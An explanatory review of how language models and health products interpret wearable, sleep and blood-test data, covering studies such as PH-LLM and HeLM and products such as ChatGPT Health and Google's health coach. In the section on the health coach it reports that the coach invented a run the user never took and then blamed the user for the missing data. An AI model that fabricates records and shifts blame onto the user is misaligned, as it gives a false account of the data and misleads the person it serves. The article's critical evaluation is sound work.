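The prompts also contained much of the analysis. They gave averages, measures of variation and, for sleep, comparisons with similar people. One prompt included the fact that a man took 33 minutes on average to reach good-quality sleep, longer than about 92 per cent of similar users. The fitness prompts also explained some of the measurements, such as that a ratio of recent to usual training load above 1.5 may mean a higher risk of injury. Good ratings therefore show that a model can select and explain prepared facts, but they are weak evidence that it can find patterns in raw data or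 recall the relevant thresholds itself.

High scores also made it hard to distinguish good answers from excellent ones, because PH-LLM received the top rating 73 per cent of the time on sleep cases. Raters often disagreed as well. The team trained language models to imitate the ratings, and the best of these agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.31 for fitness and 0.37 for sleep. However, when most scores are 4 or 5, a correlation can be low even if raters rarely differ by much.

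The raters came from the same group that wrote the human answers, and they saw all three answers to a case. The researchers acknowledge that differences in style could have revealed which answers came from a model. This might have biased the ratings in either direction.

Ratings for invented facts did not differ significantly between the models and the human experts. This could mean that the models rarely invented anything, that the experts made similar mistakes, or that raters missed many of the inventions. Planting known errors in some answers would help distinguish these explanations. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they reversed claims in cardiologists' notes to test their ECG checker.

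Causes were harder still to judge. One sleep expert explained that naps can make it hard to fall asleep by lowering the body's drive to sleep at bedtime, but that a person may also nap because they sleep too little at night, in which case the drive is high. PH-LLM's sample answer about a man who slept about six hours a night and took four long naps suggested that his sleep drive was too low. The data fit the second explanation at least as well. Experts could judge whether a suggested cause was plausible, but nobody asked the man why he napped. In the fitness cases, even the person's comments about tiredness and sore muscles came from a language model.

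### Predicting how people felt about their sleep

Cosentino and colleagues then tested whether PH-LLM could predict participants' answers to 16 questions, such as whether their sleep was refreshing and whether they felt sleepy during the day. For each question, the model had to predict whether a person gave the most extreme answer. It received 20 measurements averaged over 15 days, including sleep duration, resting heart rate and steps.

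The team tried three forms of input: the averages as text, the same text with up to seven solved cases, and the text with the output of an encoder. The encoder's input was the average and variance of each measurement, where variance reflects how much the measurement changed from day to day. The team trained the encoder on 4,978 examples and kept the language model's weights fixed. For comparison, they also trained a logistic regression for each question on the same numbers.

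| Method | Average AUROC compared with the encoder version | Range across the 16 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text, zero-shot | 0.19 lower | 0.05 to 0.31 lower |
| Text with solved cases | 0.10 lower | 0.18 lower to about equal |
| Logistic regression | About equal | 0.03 lower to 0.03 higher |

The encoder version was significantly better than both text versions on 12 of the 16 questions. The predictions were still modest, since purpose-built models for these questions reached AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.75. Based on these figures, the zero-shot model probably did worse than guessing on at least two questions, whether people got enough sleep and whether they were sleepy during the day.

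PH-LLM could therefore pass a sleep medicine exam but could not use a written list of averages to predict how people felt about their sleep. The encoder's main advantage was that it had learned from thousands of people how the measurements related to their answers, which is also the researchers' explanation. Access to the signal explains less, because the text contained the same averages that the encoder received, and including the variance in the text made little difference.

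The logistic regression did as well as PH-LLM without any knowledge of sleep medicine. PH-LLM's medical knowledge therefore added no measurable benefit once there were enough examples to learn from. In the comparisons on hospital records, local patient data likewise mattered more as their quantity grew.

The experiment also does not establish the researchers' claim that the encoder was necessary, because they did not fine-tune PH-LLM on the same examples with the measurements written as text. In later sleep-stage tests by Do and colleagues, fine-tuning on measurements written as digits brought two Gemma models close to the accuracy of OpenTSLM's encoders.

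An error in the text could also be part of the explanation. The published example prompt gives a sleep duration of 471,610 minutes, almost a year, when the intended value was probably about 472 minutes, just under eight hours. The numbers in this example are synthetic, so the real prompts may have been correct. If they contained the same error, it would have misled a model that relied on the text. It would not have affected the encoder, which received each measurement as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Multiplying everyone's sleep duration by 1,000 does not change the z-scores.

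A model can read wearable data correctly and still predict questionnaire answers poorly, because pain, worry or a crying baby can affect how someone feels about their sleep, and a watch may not record the cause. Questionnaires test whether an interpretation matches a person's experience, which expert ratings cannot do, but causes missing from the data limit how well any model can score.

### Signals that a summary leaves out

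An encoder has a clearer advantage when a signal contains information that ordinary summaries lack. *Multimodal LLMs for health grounded in individual-specific data* (Belyaeva, Cosentino and colleagues, 2023) describes HeLM, an earlier Google system that PH-LLM's encoder method follows. HeLM used spirometry, a test in which a person breathes out forcefully into a device that measures the volume of air every 10 milliseconds. The researchers turned the measurements into a 1,000-point curve, which an encoder converted into six vectors for the language model.

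HeLM predicted asthma with an AUROC of 0.75 when it had the curve as well as facts such as age, weight and cholesterol. Without the curve, it scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Asthma narrows the airways and slows airflow, so the curve contains direct evidence of the disease that the other facts lack. As with ECG-LLM, the gain comes mainly from training on measurements rather than medical text.

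The HeLM team's text-only tests are better evidence of transfer. The underlying language model predicted high blood pressure from age, sex and body mass index alone with a zero-shot AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.74 for a logistic regression trained on 10,000 people. Medical text often links high blood pressure to age and weight, so the model could do fairly well without any training cases. On major depression, which is less strongly linked to these traits, the model scored 0.54 and the logistic regression 0.60.

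The model's zero-shot score for high blood pressure fell slightly, to 0.68, when it was given 11 more facts, including cholesterol and diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two blood pressure figures). The researchers found a similar decline more generally and concluded that the model did not always make full use of numbers written as text. Tuning the model to predict disease also made it worse at conversation, so a system that estimates risk well may not be the best one to explain that risk.

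### When the prompt supplies the statistics

Another way to help a language model is to calculate the statistics first. *GHI-LLM* (Trujillo and Poellabauer, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on wearable data from 193 participants in the NetHealth study, 50 breast cancer survivors and 24 people with chronic pain. The models predicted questionnaire results for depression, stress and sleep quality. Each prompt included z-scores, a guide to interpreting the measurements, and correlations between measurements and questionnaire scores among other participants.

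GPT-5-Mini did well at comparing two people's depressive symptoms when the difference was large. It received data from two people in different groups and had to decide which had more symptoms. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each possible answer, was 0.97 when their questionnaire scores were 21 to 60 points apart, but only 0.57 when they were 1 to 5 points apart. Guessing would score 0.5, and the Llama models did no better than chance at comparing people. GPT-5-Mini also predicted whether one person's depressive symptoms would rise or fall, scoring 0.69 on the hardest version and 0.84 on an easier one.

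Trujillo and Poellabauer call their method zero-shot, but they gave the models correlations from other people's results. A simple program could multiply each z-score by its correlation and add the products. Comparing GPT-5-Mini with such a program would show how much the language model contributed. Large differences between groups might also have made some comparisons easier, if the prompt let the model recognise a person's group.

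*Perspective on Harnessing Large Language Models to Uncover Insights in Diabetes Wearable Data* (Alavi, Cha and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on glucose and smartwatch data from 113 people, 42 of whom had diabetes. The models had to identify people with diabetes, find periods of high glucose in people without it, calculate correlations and predict age. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 95.5 per cent, compared with 80.7 for GPT-4 and 66.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

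GPT-4o's score of 95.5 combines several measures, so it is not the percentage of people the model was right about. The age component depends on how each model compared with the best and worst results in the test. Some of the tasks also require little medical interpretation. For example, once the researchers have set a limit of 180 mg/dL for high glucose, a short program can find every reading above it.

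The team then used GPT-4o to look for new patterns and reported that people with diabetes were more sensitive to stress when their glucose changed. Their data support only the narrower claim that the watch gave these people higher stress scores when their glucose was high. The watch bases these scores on heart rate and heart rate variability, which exercise, illness and drugs can also affect, so a high score does not establish that someone felt stressed. The association also does not show whether stress raised glucose or high glucose affected the heart.

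### What code fixes in wearable analysis

PHIA, an agent developed by Merrill and colleagues, avoids many arithmetic errors by writing code, but the code can only carry out the analysis that a person or a model has chosen.

In a made-up week of sleep data, a watch recorded 7.1, 6.8, 7.4, 7.0 and 6.7 hours on five nights. The person did not wear it on the other two nights, and the file contains zeros for them. The average is 5.0 hours if the code includes the zeros and 7.0 if it leaves them out. The arithmetic is correct either way, but including the zeros could lead a model to warn a healthy sleeper about serious sleep loss.

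The personal health agent that Heydari and colleagues built is designed to prevent such mistakes by planning the analysis before writing code. To answer "am I getting more fit?", it must decide which measurements represent fitness, what period to compare, how to handle missing days and whether there is enough data. The team scored these plans with a language model whose scores closely matched those of data scientists. The agent's plans averaged 75.6 per cent, compared with 53.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash without the agent design. The score for checking whether there was enough data improved most, from 5.3 to 66.5 per cent.

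Data scientists also wrote 173 tests for the agent's code, based on 25 well-rated plans. The agent passed 75.5 per cent of them at the first attempt, compared with 58.4 per cent for the base model. Errors in handling the data fell from 25.4 to 11.0 per cent. Allowing the agent to correct itself up to five times raised its pass rate only to 79.0 per cent, probably because it tried again only when the code failed to run. A program that counts missing nights as zero still runs, so this error would not trigger another attempt.

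Knowledge learned from text can help with the choices that code leaves open. A model that has learned some exercise science may choose resting heart rate as a sign of fitness, since it often falls with training. The model should also account for beta-blockers, which can lower heart rate without improving fitness. Step counts can mislead too, because someone who takes up cycling may become fitter while walking less. The answer to "am I getting more fit?" therefore depends on the choice of measurement and on facts about the person that the watch did not record.

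### Clinicians, users and trust

Heydari and colleagues also tested the component that supplies medical context. It wrote health summaries for 30 people from their wearable data, blood results and questionnaires. Five clinicians compared these with summaries from the base Gemini model without knowing which system had written them. They rated 65 per cent of the agent's summaries and 30 per cent of Gemini's as useful or very useful. They also judged more often that the agent had connected different kinds of data, such as blood results and activity (79.4 per cent, against 50.0 per cent for Gemini).

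The safety ratings were less reassuring, as clinicians saw potential for mild harm in 15 per cent of cases and for moderate to severe harm in another 2 per cent. A summary can therefore seem useful overall but still contain something unsafe, which an average quality score would hide.

Ratings by ordinary users show that trust can differ from accuracy. Seventeen people compared answers to 50 health questions that included personal details such as age or an existing disease. They judged 96.9 per cent of the agent's answers trustworthy, compared with 38.7 per cent of Gemini's, even though they rated the two systems about equally for grounding answers in the person's data. They also found the agent's citations more credible. Citations can be a good reason to trust a medical fact, but they do not show that a model has interpreted someone's heart rate correctly.

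Experts also had a stronger preference than users for the complete system, which combines data analysis, medical knowledge and coaching. The 45 users who talked with the systems ranked it first 46.7 per cent of the time and PHIA first 24.4 per cent of the time. Three health experts who read the same conversations ranked the complete system first in 66.7 per cent of cases and PHIA first in 12.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that the experts noticed differences in quality that users missed.

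The tests used the Gemini 2 family, which is old by late 2026 standards, although the team found that the data analysis and medical components also improved GPT and Claude models. The study measured the quality of conversations but not whether anyone's health or habits improved. The users also discussed profiles based on other people's records, matched to their own health conditions, so they could not use their own memories to catch errors such as a missed night shift or a night without the watch counted as a night without sleep.

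## Products that interpret people's own health data

Scientific American reports that in two recent polls, a third of American adults said they had used language models for health information, including help with laboratory results. These users have an advantage over the volunteers who discussed other people's records with Heydari and colleagues' agent, because they know whether they went running yesterday or switched watches. But they usually don't know what a clinician would conclude from the same data.

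### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and gave access to a small group from a waiting list. It opened a revised version to US adults on 23 July. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, reported the Android release in November.

Users can connect ChatGPT to Apple Health, records from many US hospitals, the clinic chain One Medical and Function Health, which sells blood tests. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Android phones supply data through Google's Health Connect. Data from Garmin, Oura and WHOOP devices arrive the same way, but OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, warns that some manufacturers' own scores may not transfer. ChatGPT may therefore receive a night's sleep data without the sleep score the user sees in the Oura app.

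OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the company's evaluations help the model do well at tasks such as explaining laboratory results and interpreting wearable data, and that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Since September, users have been able to select a chart or a blood result and get an explanation without typing a question. ChatGPT can also send an update when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data, so a user may receive an interpretation before giving any context.

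### What OpenAI has published about accuracy

OpenAI's main public evidence comes from conversations rather than connected measurements. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. In each task, the model writes the next reply, and a grader scores it against criteria that physicians wrote for that case (*InclusionMed*, 2026). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on this test. This is evidence of better answers to clinicians' questions, but not of how well the models interpret ten years of heart rate data. *MDIA* also cautions that such benchmarks can't replace clinical trials and that a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own models.

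OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Both responded to representative health conversations. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated the model's above the human ones. OpenAI reports no separate result for measurement data.

In the same announcement, OpenAI says the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71 per cent in two months, but it doesn't give the starting share, so the current share is unknown. If 1 per cent of responses were flagged at first, 0.29 per cent still would be, or 2.9 million of every billion responses. OpenAI puts its health traffic at billions of messages a week. Only the early testers could use ChatGPT Health when the announcement came out in June, so the figure is weak evidence about answers based on connected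 data.

Physicians did test the product with connected health data before the July launch, but OpenAI's announcement gives no results from those tests.

### Ten years of Apple Watch data

*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the most detailed independent test. In January, Fowler gave ChatGPT Health 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked for a simple score for his heart health. It gave him an F. The grade rose to a D after he connected his medical records, and it varied between F and B when he repeated the question.

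Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F and considered his risk of a heart attack very low. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless". Claude, which gained similar features a few days after ChatGPT, gave Fowler a C. When he asked again, its grades varied only between C and B−.

The errors arose at different stages.

| What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
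|---|---|
| ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's VO2 max, which can be too low | Sensor's estimate, then inference |
| Resting heart rate jumped with each new watch, and ChatGPT treated the data as a clear health signal | Sensor's estimate, then inference |
| ChatGPT lost track of Fowler's age, gender and some recent vital signs, and sometimes left out his blood tests | Reading |
| Neither product suggested a test for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that Fowler's doctor decided to check | Advice |

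VO2 max is the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask, while a watch only estimates it. Independent researchers have found that Apple Watch estimates can be 13 per cent too low on average. A person with a true value of 40 would see about 35, and a model could interpret that number correctly but still underestimate the person's fitness.

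Switching watches created a similar problem. Suppose someone's resting heart rate averages 58 on an old watch and 63 from the first day with a new one. A loss of fitness would normally develop over weeks, so the sudden jump suggests a difference between the devices. A model needs the date of the switch, and it should consider a device difference before it reports a health trend.

Medical text should have helped ChatGPT with the overall judgement, because doctors commonly estimate the risk of heart disease from facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. ChatGPT had Fowler's blood pressure and cholesterol but still based much of its negative assessment on VO2 max. Capstick and colleagues found something similar in GPT-3.5-turbo, which had useful knowledge about infections but didn't apply it in its own predictions.

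The question probably caused some of the variation, since medicine has no standard way to turn a decade of watch data into a letter grade. A response could have included this explanation and an established risk estimate instead of a grade. Both products refused to predict the age at which Fowler would die, so they could decline questions of this kind.

Claude's steadier grades aren't necessarily more accurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Claude gave Fowler's VO2 max a D+ without enough caution about the estimate. OpenAI could not reproduce ChatGPT's wide swings in grades and suggested that the model might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation.

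One person's data can't show how well either product works for others. In MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026), a US health official whose daughter has a rare disease describes ChatGPT Health very differently from Fowler, the Washington Post columnist. Fowler also found it useful for plotting his data and for narrow questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children.

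ChatGPT's models have changed several times since Fowler's test. In October, ChatGPT began using GPT-6 Sol on the main paid plans and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Repeating the test on the same data would show whether the newer models handle the watch's errors better.

### Invented workouts in Google's health coach

Google's health coach made a simpler error in May 2026. Android Authority reports that Will Sattelberg, a writer at 9to5Google, tried the coach with the Fitbit Air. It correctly mentioned his sleep and a workout from the day before, but it also described a five-mile run he had never taken. OECD's *Google AI Health Coach Fabricates Fitness Data, Undermining Trust* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, adds that the coach then blamed the user for the missing data.

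The coach made a reading error when it described a run that hadn't happened. Models made a similar error in Asadi and colleagues' experiments when they described missing images. More medical knowledge would not have prevented the coach's error, but software could catch many such errors by checking that every workout in an answer matches an entry in the exercise log. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* lists numerical reasoning about sleep and activity data as the first thing the coach needs, but correct calculations don't help if the coach adds an event that isn't in the data.

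Other complaints are harder to trace to a cause. TechRadar describes users whose walks or laundry folding appeared as swimming workouts. The software that classifies movements might have made that mistake before the language model received the data, in which case the coach correctly interpreted a false record. Another user received an analysis of their exercise form, which their Fitbit could not measure. The language model is a more likely source of that error.

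### Blood results and missing context

A blood result needs less interpretation, because the report usually gives the value and its normal range. In *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (Weinstock, 2026), a magazine columnist describes asking ChatGPT why two of her results were high. Her ferritin, a protein that stores iron, was 203.73 µg/L, above the upper limit of 150. Her vitamin B12 was 1,669 ng/L, more than double the normal level.

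ChatGPT's first answer to Weinstock listed liver disease, chronic inflammation, blood disorders, heavy alcohol use and, less commonly, some cancers. It asked about her age, sex and supplements only after she sent a second, more anxious question. She then remembered that she was taking many supplements and had received a vitamin infusion two weeks earlier, which probably explained her B12 result.

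ChatGPT read the results correctly, and the diseases it listed can raise these levels. Its inference was weaker because it started with diseases before asking about supplements, a common and harmless cause. It knew enough to ask about them but did so too late. It also attributed the slightly raised ferritin to mild inflammation, which is plausible, but Weinstock does not report that anyone confirmed it.

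Tests of laboratory explanations can miss problems that depend on information outside the report. *MedRepBench* (2025) has a language model check whether an explanation invents tests, values, units or normal ranges that are not in the report, compares values with their ranges correctly, and avoids unsupported diagnoses. These checks would catch an invented result. But if a vitamin infusion is the likely cause of a result and the report doesn't mention it, they can't detect that the explanation missed that cause.

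Factual questions about laboratory medicine cover even less of the task. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* describes a study in which ChatGPT answered 50.7 per cent of 65 questions correctly and another 23.1 per cent partly or incompletely. The study tested an early version of ChatGPT on general questions, so it is poor evidence of how well current products explain a person's own results.

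A model can name a cause that wearable data can't establish. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) recounts how an engineer gave Claude his calendar and heart rate data and asked which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a "prime suspect". The data could at most show that his heart beat faster around meetings with that person, which would also happen if those meetings usually followed a coffee or a walk across the office. A better answer would also have challenged the engineer's assumption that a colleague was responsible.

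### Tests with typed questions

Several larger studies test the health advice models give in response to typed questions or case descriptions. When a description already states the symptoms and findings, the model has little measurement data to interpret, so these studies mostly measure how well models draw inferences and give advice.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies. This is serious evidence about the product's advice, but the test did not measure how well it reads a heart rate chart.

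Chatbots' accuracy on health questions varies widely between studies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) describes a test in which five chatbots answered just over half of 250 health questions correctly. The researcher, Nicholas Tiller, judged a fifth of the wrong answers dangerous. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, blinded reviewers accepted 132 of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers about breathing problems, or 88 per cent. The studies used different questions, models and standards, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress, and neither result can serve as an error rate for products that interpret connected health data.

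### What a reliable error rate would require

Fowler's grades and the invented run Sattelberg reported show that these failures happen and what they look like to a user, but not how common they are. People are more likely to publish an account of an invented run than of an accurate sleep summary, and nobody outside the companies knows how many ordinary answers there were for each reported failure.

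To estimate an error rate, a company or regulator would need a random sample of real conversations that used connected data, with the users' consent. Reviewers would check each statement against the original measurements, and clinicians would interpret the same data before seeing the model's answer. Some users would also need a follow-up, because even a clinician may not know at the time whether an interpretation is right. Published results should separate sensor, reading, inference and advice errors, and give the model version, the device and the number of conversations. They should also separate simple questions from open ones. Otherwise, thousands of correct answers about whether a potassium level is normal could hide frequent errors about ten-year trends.

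Asking the same question repeatedly would reveal swings in the answers like the ones Fowler saw, but repeated answers don't count as new patients. The 960 triage responses, for example, came from only 60 basic cases.

The sample also has to be large enough to detect dangerous errors. In the study of breathing problems, 150 answers were enough to estimate the share of ChatGPT's answers that were acceptable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 81.8 to 92.3 per cent, but ruling out rare dangerous errors takes far more. If reviewers find none in n independent conversations, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For 150 conversations, that limit is 2 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous error.

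US regulators may not require such figures. In January 2026, Marty Makary, commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, said the agency should "get out of the way" of AI innovation but would need to review products that make medical or clinical claims. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their products as sources of information rather than diagnosis.
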